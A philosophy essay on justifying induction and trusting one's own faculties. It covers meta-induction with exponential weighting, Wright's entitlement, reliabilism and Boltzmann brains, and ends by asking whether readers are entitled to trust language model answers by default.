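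She could just as well give equal probability to every possible number of wet days, from 0 to 1,000. She would then give a probability of only about 10% to a number between 450 and 550, and after 1,000 dry days she would be 99.9% confident that the next day would be dry. Averaging over all possible worlds therefore requires a decision about which possibilities to treat as equally probable, as it did when Hoffman and his colleagues averaged over all possible fitness functions.

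Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, emphasises that his theorems cover more than the uniform prior. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, each does better than the other on equally many priors. So a defender of induction needs a reason to prefer the priors that favour it, and calling the uniform prior odd isn't enough. It isn't obvious, though, why the number of priors on each side should matter.

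The tie between methods also depends on how we score them. Suppose a forecaster states a probability of rain each day, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). If we count every possible sequence of outcomes equally, someone who always forecasts 50% has an average penalty of 0.25 a day, while someone who always forecasts 0% or 100% averages 0.5. Cautious forecasts therefore score better than confident ones, but this still doesn't favour induction over counter-induction.

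### Reichenbach's argument

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if any method will, having given up trying to show that it will succeed. His version of induction, the straight rule, estimates how often something will happen in the long run by how often it has happened so far. For example, if the share of wet days settles down to some value, the straight rule eventually finds that value. If the share never settles down, there is no value for any method to find.

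Sterkenburg lists several weaknesses in this argument, including that infinitely many other rules also succeed in the long run. For example, a rule could forecast the chance of rain by taking the share of wet days so far and adding 1,000 divided by the number of days, up to a maximum of 100%. This rule also converges to the right value, but it forecasts certain rain for the first 1,000 days whatever happens.

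A worse problem is that people can sometimes predict events whose frequency never settles. Suppose the weather is dry for one day, wet for two, dry for four, wet for eight, and so on. The share of wet days will keep swinging between about a third and two thirds, but someone who spots the pattern can predict every later day correctly. Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice the forecaster's success and infer that it would continue. He never worked out how one rule could apply both to the weather and to the people who forecast it, and the two applications can give conflicting predictions.

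### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz separates two applications of induction. Object-induction predicts events from past events. Meta-induction combines the current predictions of different methods, which may include object-induction, astrology and clairvoyance, according to their past success. He uses results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

A forecaster who copies whichever method has done best so far can do much worse than the best method. Suppose one method always predicts rain and another always predicts a dry day. If the forecaster has to say "wet" or "dry", the weather could be the opposite of his prediction on all 1,000 days, although one of the two methods must have been right on at least 500 of them. He can avoid this by stating probabilities and mixing the methods' forecasts. If he forecasts an 80% chance of rain, he loses 0.2 points if it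 rains and 0.8 if it stays dry.

The standard method is exponential weighting. With *N* methods and *T* rounds, it works like this:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the average of the methods' forecasts, counting each in proportion to its weight.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each method's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*).
4. Repeat from step 2.

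With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a method that loses a full point has its weight cut by about 13%. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi prove in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) that the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best single method by at most

> √((*T* ln *N*) / 2)

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds this is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34 points, which is 0.034 a round.

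| Rounds | Methods | Excess loss is at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.7 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33.9 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 58.8 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 83.1 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 339 | 0.003 |

The bound requires the loss in each round to be between 0 and 1 and the loss function to be convex, which means that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an enemy who knows the algorithm.

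### Why the proof needs no uniformity

The proof follows the total weight of all the methods, which starts at *N*. Let *L* be the forecaster's total loss and *L*\* the total loss of the best method.

1. The total weight at the end is at least the best method's own weight, exp(−η*L*\*).
2. If the forecaster loses ℓ points in a round, the methods lose at least ℓ on average, counted by weight. This shrinks the total weight to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was.
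3. So after *T* rounds the total weight is at most *N* × exp(−η*L* + η²*T*/8).
4. The amount in step 1 can't be larger than the amount in step 3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, each term on the right is about 17, which gives the 34 points. When the forecaster loses points, the methods he has given most weight must lose points too, which reduces the total weight. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best method, so he can't keep losing unless that method loses too.

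No step depends on any connection between one day's weather and the next. Step 2 uses a lemma of Hoeffding's, whose inequality for test scores required the questions to be drawn at random. Here the lemma applies to the weights, which add up to a fixed total as probabilities do. The forecaster chose these weights himself, so the lemma applies whether or not the weather is random.

He has to know the number of rounds beforehand to set η. Chernov (2010) removes this requirement in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* by letting η shrink as the rounds go by. The excess loss is then at most √(*T* ln *N*) after any number of rounds, or about 48 points for 10 methods after 1,000 rounds. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, this bound rules out methods that do badly for a long time before they improve.

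For some ways of scoring, the guarantee is much stronger. Suppose the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, as in pretraining a language model. Sterkenburg points out that exponential weighting with η = 1 is then Bayesian updating that starts with equal confidence in every method. It gives the whole sequence of outcomes the average of the ten methods' probabilities, which is at least a tenth of the highest. The excess loss is therefore at most ln 10, or about 2.3 points, however many rounds there are.

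### How this fits with no free lunch

If a method's loss each day is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, every method loses an average of 500 points over all possible sequences of 1,000 days. Exponential weighting is therefore no better than its rivals on that average, but its losses vary greatly between sequences. For example, it might combine "always wet" and "always dry". If all 1,000 days are dry, it loses about 10 points, while someone who always forecasts 50% loses 500. On an irregular sequence it may lose more than the 50% forecaster, but by no more than 19 points. Its average is still 500 because it does much better than 50% forecasts on a few sequences and slightly worse on a great many.

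Wolpert claims that Schurz's approach favours an induction-friendly prior, one that treats all frequencies as equally likely. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction isn't tied to any prior. He is right about the bound, because a result that holds for each sequence separately doesn't depend on how probable the sequences are. But estimating how likely meta-induction is to produce a large advantage does require a prior.

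A forecaster also has to leave out most of the conceivable methods if he is to learn from experience. Suppose he tries to be completely open-minded and includes one method for every possible sequence of 1,000 wet and dry days. One of these 2¹⁰⁰⁰ methods is always right, but the bound allows an excess of 589 points, which is worse than forecasting 50% throughout. He will in fact forecast 50% throughout, because whatever has happened so far, the methods that predict rain tomorrow have the same total weight as those that don't.

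### The best of a bad set

The bound shows that meta-induction is close to optimal among the available methods, not that it is reliable. If the best of ten astrologers loses 480 points in 1,000 rounds, the bound guarantees only that the forecaster will lose no more than 514.

The bound also doesn't guarantee a quick recovery if the world changes. Suppose science makes perfect forecasts for 500 days while a rival is always wrong, and then the rival is always right and science always wrong for another 500. A forecaster who combines them by exponential weighting puts nearly all his weight on science by day 500, and shifts it to the rival so slowly that he loses about 491 points in the second half. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because each method lost 500 points overall. Hume worried about this sort of change, and the proof doesn't show that it is unlikely.

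A forecaster who must choose how to combine the available methods still has a reason to choose an optimal way, one that can't do much worse than the best of those methods. Sterkenburg objects to calling this justification merely "pragmatic". Success here means accurate prediction, so he thinks a guarantee of success whenever success is possible is the right kind of reason for belief, though a weaker one than a guarantee of reliability.

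### From meta-induction to science

Most people want to know whether they should trust science, not a weighted average of science and astrology. Schurz therefore adds a second step, arguing that object-induction has been the most successful method so far, so meta-induction now justifies favouring it. This argument relies on the past record, but Schurz thinks it isn't circular, because the mathematical result has already justified following methods with good records.

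Sterkenburg thinks the second step needs a very strong premise. Suppose science has lost 45 points and nine rivals have lost 50 each. Science has the best record, but with η at 0.136 it gets only about 18% of the weight. If it forecasts rain and all nine rivals forecast a dry day, meta-induction gives rain an 18% chance. If science had lost only 20 points, it would have about 87% of the weight. So following meta-induction amounts to following science only if science has been ahead by a wide margin.

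Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also attacks this step. She argues that it depends on an "approximation condition" that nobody can defend, and concludes that Schurz hasn't yet solved Hume's problem. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a weaker condition is enough. The size of the margin is a factual question. It seems very wide for forecasts of eclipses or the effects of vaccines, but this is less clear for forecasts of elections or the economy.

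Sterkenburg's second objection is that the argument justifies relying on science's predictions for now, but not a policy of always using scientific methods. If astrologers started to make much better forecasts than scientists, meta-induction would eventually favour astrology. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, offers a new version of the argument that he says can justify general conclusions as well as the next few predictions. A justification for now would be enough for a driver who wants to know whether to trust her gauge this afternoon.

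A third difficulty is deciding which methods to include, since people keep inventing new ones. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that holds as the collection grows. Schurz replies in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) that the result still holds if the number of methods grows less than exponentially with time. That condition covers any plausible rate at which people could propose methods, but not the open-minded forecaster's collection, which doubles with every extra day.

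Some new methods cause trouble for meta-induction even in small numbers. Suppose someone proposes to agree with science until the end of this year and then predict the opposite. Applied to past cases, this method has exactly the same record as science, so meta-induction gives the two equal weight. On New Year's Day, meta-induction will forecast a 50% chance of anything about which science is certain. This resembles a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of observations fits many incompatible regularities. Schurz applies an extension of his theorem to Goodman's problem. Even without the extension, the new method can't distort the forecasts much for long, because it loses weight every time it is wrong. But most of us would reject the method before New Year's Day, and comparing records gives us no grounds for doing so.

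### Who keeps the score

Meta-induction needs correct records, because the bound applies to the losses that the forecaster writes down. Suppose he records the wrong weather on 50 of the 1,000 days. Each mistake can change his recorded loss and the best method's by up to a point each, so his true excess loss could be as high as 134 points instead of 34. He also has to remember which method made which forecast, do the arithmetic correctly, and follow the proof correctly.

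A forecaster who uses meta-induction and looks out of the window to see whether it rained is relying on his eyes. Alston's crystal gazer could use the same algorithm but check past weather in her ball. If the ball's reports of past weather always matched its forecasts, it would get a perfect score, and the algorithm would give her eyes less weight whenever they disagreed with it. The theorem would hold for her scores as well as his. Meta-induction therefore offers a way to avoid Hume's circle to someone who already has trustworthy records, but it doesn't determine which source she should use to keep them.

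## Trusting one's own faculties without a prior proof

A forecaster who looks out of the window to see whether it rained trusts his eyes. If he had them tested first, he would still have to trust his eyes or ears to learn the result. Several philosophers conclude that we have to trust some of our faculties before we can argue that they are reliable, though they disagree about what makes this trust reasonable.

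Their views also raise a problem about less respectable sources. If people may trust their eyes without proof, perhaps a gazer may trust her crystal ball, and a disciple may trust a guru who says he is never wrong. The hardest case is someone who is consistently deluded, such as a man whose brain was put in a vat last night and to whom it now seems that he is walking in a park.

### Reid's first principles

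Thomas Reid counted the reliability of our natural faculties among the first principles, which people know without deriving them from anything else. A sceptic who rejects his senses because of an argument still trusts his reason, and Reid asked why he should, since both faculties have the same origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid thought it enough to show that Descartes's demon is no more likely than the world we seem to perceive. That seems insufficient, because a neutral person would give the two equal confidence if they were equally likely. Reid therefore needs common sense to have an advantage from the start.

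The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. We can't show that eyes work just by thinking about them, as we perhaps can show that all triangles have three angles. Reid replies that we know our eyes work through a special faculty, common sense. But then we have only common sense to rely on for the belief that common sense is reliable, just as a disciple might have only his guru's word that the guru is reliable.

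Reid can answer that the guru's claims don't look like first principles. Nearly everybody accepts a first principle, children accept it before anyone teaches them, and nobody can get through a day without relying on it. These criteria exclude the guru and the crystal ball, but not a delusion that the whole species shares. Reid also has to rely on his own senses to find out what nearly everybody accepts.

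### Hinges and entitlement

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that every inquiry leaves some assumptions untested. A historian checks a story about Napoleon, but not whether every report about him rests on illusion or forgery. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He held that nobody knows or can justify these assumptions, and he may have thought they were neither true nor false, although "sense perception is reliable" looks like a claim that could be false.

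In the first half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), Crispin Wright grants that our faculties could be unreliable, but looks for a right to trust them anyway. Suppose a woman wants evidence that she isn't dreaming. A test can help only if she already has reason to think she didn't dream the test, so she can't get the evidence. The sceptic concludes that she has no warrant at all for believing she is awake. Wright replies that this follows only if all warrant consists of evidence.

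Wright's main proposal concerns the presuppositions of an inquiry, which are the things a person couldn't doubt without also doubting what the inquiry shows. She is entitled to trust a presupposition if:

- she has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false, and
- any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. She has assumed that her eyes and memory were working, and that no book appeared or vanished while she counted. She could have her eyes tested, but she would need them to read the optician's report. If she had to check every such assumption first, she would never finish counting.

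This trust has to be more than a willingness to act. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving, with nothing to eat but unfamiliar fruit. Crusoe should eat it, and he can do so while doubting that it is edible. But nobody can reasonably believe that it is snowing because she sees snow while remaining undecided about whether her eyes work.

Wright uses the example of a gambler who predicts horse races by rolling dice to show what his conditions exclude. The gambler presupposes that the dice can pick winners, but anyone can test this by watching the races. Eyesight is a more secure source than dice, so the second condition fails. The second condition also fails for a crystal ball that reports yesterday's weather and for a guru who answers questions about ordinary things.

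It is harder to exclude a guru who speaks only of invisible spirits, because nobody has a better way to check what he says. Wright admits that these conditions support trust in a faculty only if its subject matter is already granted, so they don't entitle anyone to believe even in a material world. He sketches a further entitlement that might cover belief in a material world, but he has no firm answer to what would prevent a similar entitlement to believe in wood spirits.

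The man in the vat has the same entitlement as anyone else, since he has no reason to think his eyes have stopped working. Wright designed entitlement to be independent of a person's actual situation because he is asking what a conscientious person may claim, and even a conscientious person could have the bad luck to be in a vat.

Wright also worries about a problem he calls leaching. If a woman merely trusts that there is a material world, it isn't obvious how she could *know* that there is a hand in front of her. He replies that she may still know it, and has to give up only the claim to know that she knows. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection is still unresolved. *On Epistemic Alchemy* objects that Wright makes it too easy to turn a mere entitlement into a justified belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that once the woman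 is entitled to trust her eyes, nothing in Wright's account seems to stop her from using them to compile a track record in their favour.

### Alston's practical argument

Alston complained in 1993 that a circular argument doesn't give people what they need, but he defended perception in another way. He argued that people can't investigate anything, including which sources are reliable, without using some way of forming beliefs, and they can't stop forming beliefs. Replacing their familiar practices would be very difficult, and nobody could give the new ones a non-circular defence either. So it is reasonable to keep using the practices that are firmly rooted in people's lives.

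Alston's argument excludes crystal balls in a society where hardly anyone consults them, but it would support an oracle that everyone learned to consult as a child. Persistent contradictions might eventually count against the oracle, but a consistent delusion wouldn't produce any.

A sceptic can accept the whole argument. He can agree that it is sensible to look before crossing a road and still deny that anyone has a reason to think that what they see is true. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation that is a patient's only hope. That gives her a good reason to have the operation, but no reason to expect it to save her.

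According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard makes the same criticism of Wright, who argues that people would be paralysed if they took nothing for granted. *Entitlement, value and rationality* (Pedersen 2009) considers the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the facts are. If a woman's eyes work, trusting them will give her many true beliefs, and if they don't, she has nothing better to use. This defence is not purely practical, because her aim is truth and not just survival. But it still gives her no reason to think that her eyes work, so the sceptic's point stands, and Wright himself describes his project as damage limitation.

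Alston gave up the practical argument in 2005. He settled for a simpler view, close to Wittgenstein's, but did not say what entitles anyone to the basic commitments that Wittgenstein called hinges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how this view differs from scepticism. Unlike the ancient sceptics, Alston at least did not recommend suspending belief.

### Reliabilists and their circles

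A young child who sees a red cube knows that it is there, even if she is unable to wonder whether her eyes are reliable. In *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, Altschul (2012) uses this case against theories that, unlike reliabilism, require her to establish first that her eyes are reliable.

But then she could later use her eyes to certify her eyes, as Roxanne did with her gauge. James Van Cleve accepts this because he thinks the only alternative is that nobody knows anything. Michael Bergmann accepts it only if the person neither doubts the source nor ought to. He calls the circle benign in that case and malignant otherwise.

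Altschul thinks this is still too generous. Someone who certifies his eyes by repeatedly comparing what he sees with how things look to him seems irresponsible, even if he has never doubted them. Altschul prefers Tyler Burge's division of warrant into entitlement, which a believer can have without being able to give reasons, and justification, which requires reasons the believer can examine. The child is entitled to believe "there is a red cube", but Altschul argues that this warrant doesn't carry over to "my eyes are right this time", which she would have to infer. So she can know about the cube without being able to certify her eyes.

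A reliabilist can say that real crystal balls fail because they are unreliable but, as Alston complained, this doesn't help a gazer decide whether to trust hers. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, argues that circular arguments face a dilemma. If their premises need very little to be justified, the arguments work for disreputable sources too. If the premises need evidence strong enough to prevent this, the arguments presuppose their conclusions.

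The reliabilist denies that the man in the vat is justified in trusting his eyes, because he can no longer learn anything about his surroundings from them, even though he reasons as carefully as he did yesterday. Wright holds that the man is still entitled to trust them. The two verdicts are compatible, because the man can be blameless for trusting his eyes even though he is in no position to form accurate beliefs about his surroundings.

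Ernest Sosa distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which is a true belief from a reliable source, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires a coherent view of one's sources and why they are reliable. A crystal gazer whose ball happened to work could have animal knowledge, but she would struggle to reconcile its reliability with everything else she knows about glass. The man in the vat may have a perfectly coherent view of his eyes, but he lacks animal knowledge of the park, so he can't have reflective knowledge of it either.

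Cohen and Van Cleve object that reflective knowledge is still too easy to get. Someone can use her eyes to compile a record of their successes, conclude that they are reliable, and thereby make her beliefs more coherent. Sosa thinks that such circles are inevitable and have some value. The objection succeeds if that record is her only reason to trust her eyes, but it is weaker if she has also studied lenses, retinas and nerves, because she could have discovered that her eyes work badly.

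### Using a method and citing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky treats "should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question. He answers that his brain doesn't always work, so he asks which problems it handles well. Evolution gives him reason to doubt its ability at mathematics, but also to think it isn't hopeless at everything. He has to use his brain to reach these conclusions, but he has nothing better, and using less of what he knows wouldn't make them more accurate. He exempts no principle from this examination, not even the ones he uses to carry it out.

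In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky denies that this is circular logic. It helps to separate using a method from citing it as a premise. The rule-circular defence of induction uses induction to get from a record of past predictions to a forecast, but its only premise is the record, which could have been bad. Compare:

> Induction works.
> Therefore induction works.

No past event could have changed this result. Yudkowsky's own example is a sheet of paper that states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet's claim to be true does not remove the need to examine helium.

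Yudkowsky also distinguishes whether induction works from why it works. Someone may use induction to estimate whether her next prediction will come true, but "because induction works" doesn't explain why the universe is regular. He admits that he hasn't formalised the difference between reflection and circular logic.

An ordinary crystal gazer also has eyes and a memory, so if she reflects in this way she can notice the ball's mistakes. Yudkowsky suggests a similar test for religious faith: whether it can supply the hundredth digit of pi. But a mind that trusted only the ball would examine the ball by gazing into it, and might find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't think such a mind's coherence would count for much. An imaginary map and four copies of it agree with each other just as five accurate maps of a city do. He thinks human minds are better placed because natural selection shaped them,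 though he had to learn this from biology. He offers no argument that would persuade a consistently deluded mind, and doesn't claim to have one.

### What takes trust away

On all these views, trust lasts only until there is a good enough reason against it. Altschul describes two kinds of reason. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. Someone who knows that they are equal has evidence against what she sees, though her eyes are fine. If she learns instead that her optic nerve has just been severed, she has evidence against her vision as a source, and she can't conclude that the room is dark because it looks dark to her.

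Ignorance about a source is different from evidence that it is unreliable. The child with the cube has no opinion about her eyes, but she still knows that the cube is there. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that she has taken a drug which makes half its users misread letters in the same way every time. She reads an eye chart, then looks again to check. Her reading would seem correct to her whether or not the drug had affected her, so checking leaves the chance that her eyesight is sound at one half.

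A circular argument can't restore her trust, because the doctor's news removed her justification for believing anything she reads, including the argument's premises. She needs a source that the news gives her no reason to doubt. If a friend who hasn't taken the drug reads the chart aloud and names the same letters the patient sees, the patient has good reason to trust her eyes again.

*Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) reports that Bergmann concedes this about doubts, but thinks people don't have such doubts about their faculties. He may be right about eyesight, but Roxanne didn't doubt her gauge either. Barnett argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to judge its own reliability. On that view, Roxanne's mistake began when she relied on the gauge for the fuel level.

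### Boltzmann brains

A theory can also undermine the evidence for it. The physicist Sean Carroll discusses a striking case in "Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad" (2017). Some cosmological theories imply that the universe will last forever at a very low temperature that never quite reaches zero. Its particles will keep moving at random, and given unlimited time they will form every possible arrangement. How often an arrangement forms depends on how far it lowers the entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder:

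> frequency ∝ exp(−Δ*S*)

Here Δ*S* is the fall in entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A single brain requires a much smaller fall than a planet full of living things, so isolated brains form far more often than planets do. Physicists call them Boltzmann brains, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Ordinary observers exist only for a limited time after the Big Bang, but Boltzmann brains keep forming forever. A few will happen to match the brain of a present-day cosmologist exactly, including her memories, and over unlimited time there will be vastly more of these than there are cosmologists. This leads to trouble:

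1. The cosmologist believes the theory because of observations she remembers.
2. The theory implies that almost every brain with exactly her memories formed by chance, and that its memories record nothing.
3. So if she believes the theory, she should think that her memories are almost certainly worthless.
4. But then she has no reason to believe the theory.

Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they can't be both true and justifiably believed. Observations don't refute them, since a Boltzmann brain could seem to remember the same ones.

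The woman who took the drug had a reason for doubt that didn't depend on her reading, but the cosmologist's reason depends on the memories it discredits. If the cosmologist gives up the theory because her memories are worthless, she no longer has any reason to think they are worthless, and they seem to support the theory again. Plantinga claimed that naturalism is unstable in a similar way, but evolved brains had to find food, whereas a Boltzmann brain's memories could be true only by coincidence.

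This instability doesn't show that the theory is false, because the universe might be one in which nobody could justifiably believe the truth about it. Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. This is sensible, but it is also a case of default trust. He dismisses the possibility that his evidence is worthless, and he couldn't have learned to do this from the evidence.

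### Whether a language model gets the benefit of the doubt

Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, trace Burge's concept of entitlement to his 1993 paper "Content Preservation", which applied it to testimony. Burge argued that a person may accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. His reason was that intelligible statements normally come from a rational source, and a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. So a traveller who asks a stranger the time doesn't need evidence that the stranger's past answers were accurate before accepting the reply.

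A language model's statements are also intelligible and look like claims that something is true. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words may refer to things because people have used those words to refer to them. Its answers would then often pass on what people have written. It would be odd if a reader could accept a sentence from an unfamiliar encyclopedia but not the same sentence from a model.

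*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives one reason not to extend Burge's argument to language models. If a model lacks the intentions that meaning requires, it isn't presenting anything as true. Even if its outputs do have meaning, the link Burge relied on between intelligible statements and true ones is weaker for models than for people, given how developers train and test models. A person who names someone's exact birthday usually has some reason to think it is right, or knows that he is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, all as intelligible as the correct one.

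Even if users start out entitled to trust a model's answers without prior proof, they can lose that entitlement. Someone who knows how often GPT-5.5 guessed wrongly in a test of factual knowledge has a reason to doubt its answers to similar questions, though not its answer to an easy question such as what the capital of France is.

Asking the model whether it is reliable wouldn't help establish that it is. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable. But it defends judging a witness by a rich body of his own testimony, if one does so critically. A witness who describes a whole afternoon in detail has many chances to contradict himself, and so does a model that answers a thousand related questions. Checking for contradictions can expose careless invention, but not an error that the model repeats consistently.

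Wright's conditions suggest a more general reason not to trust models by default. People are entitled to trust their eyes partly because they have no more secure way to check them. But they can check a model by asking it questions whose answers they already know, as they can check the gambler's dice by watching the races, although the model may well pass. Trust in other people is easier to justify by default, since a child can't test adults before she has learned from them how to ask a question.

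A user with good test results doesn't need a default entitlement. Under Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, she may be justified simply because the model is reliable. But the comparison with dice holds only while people have more secure ways of answering some of the same questions. If they learned about a subject only from models, they would have much less to check the models against.
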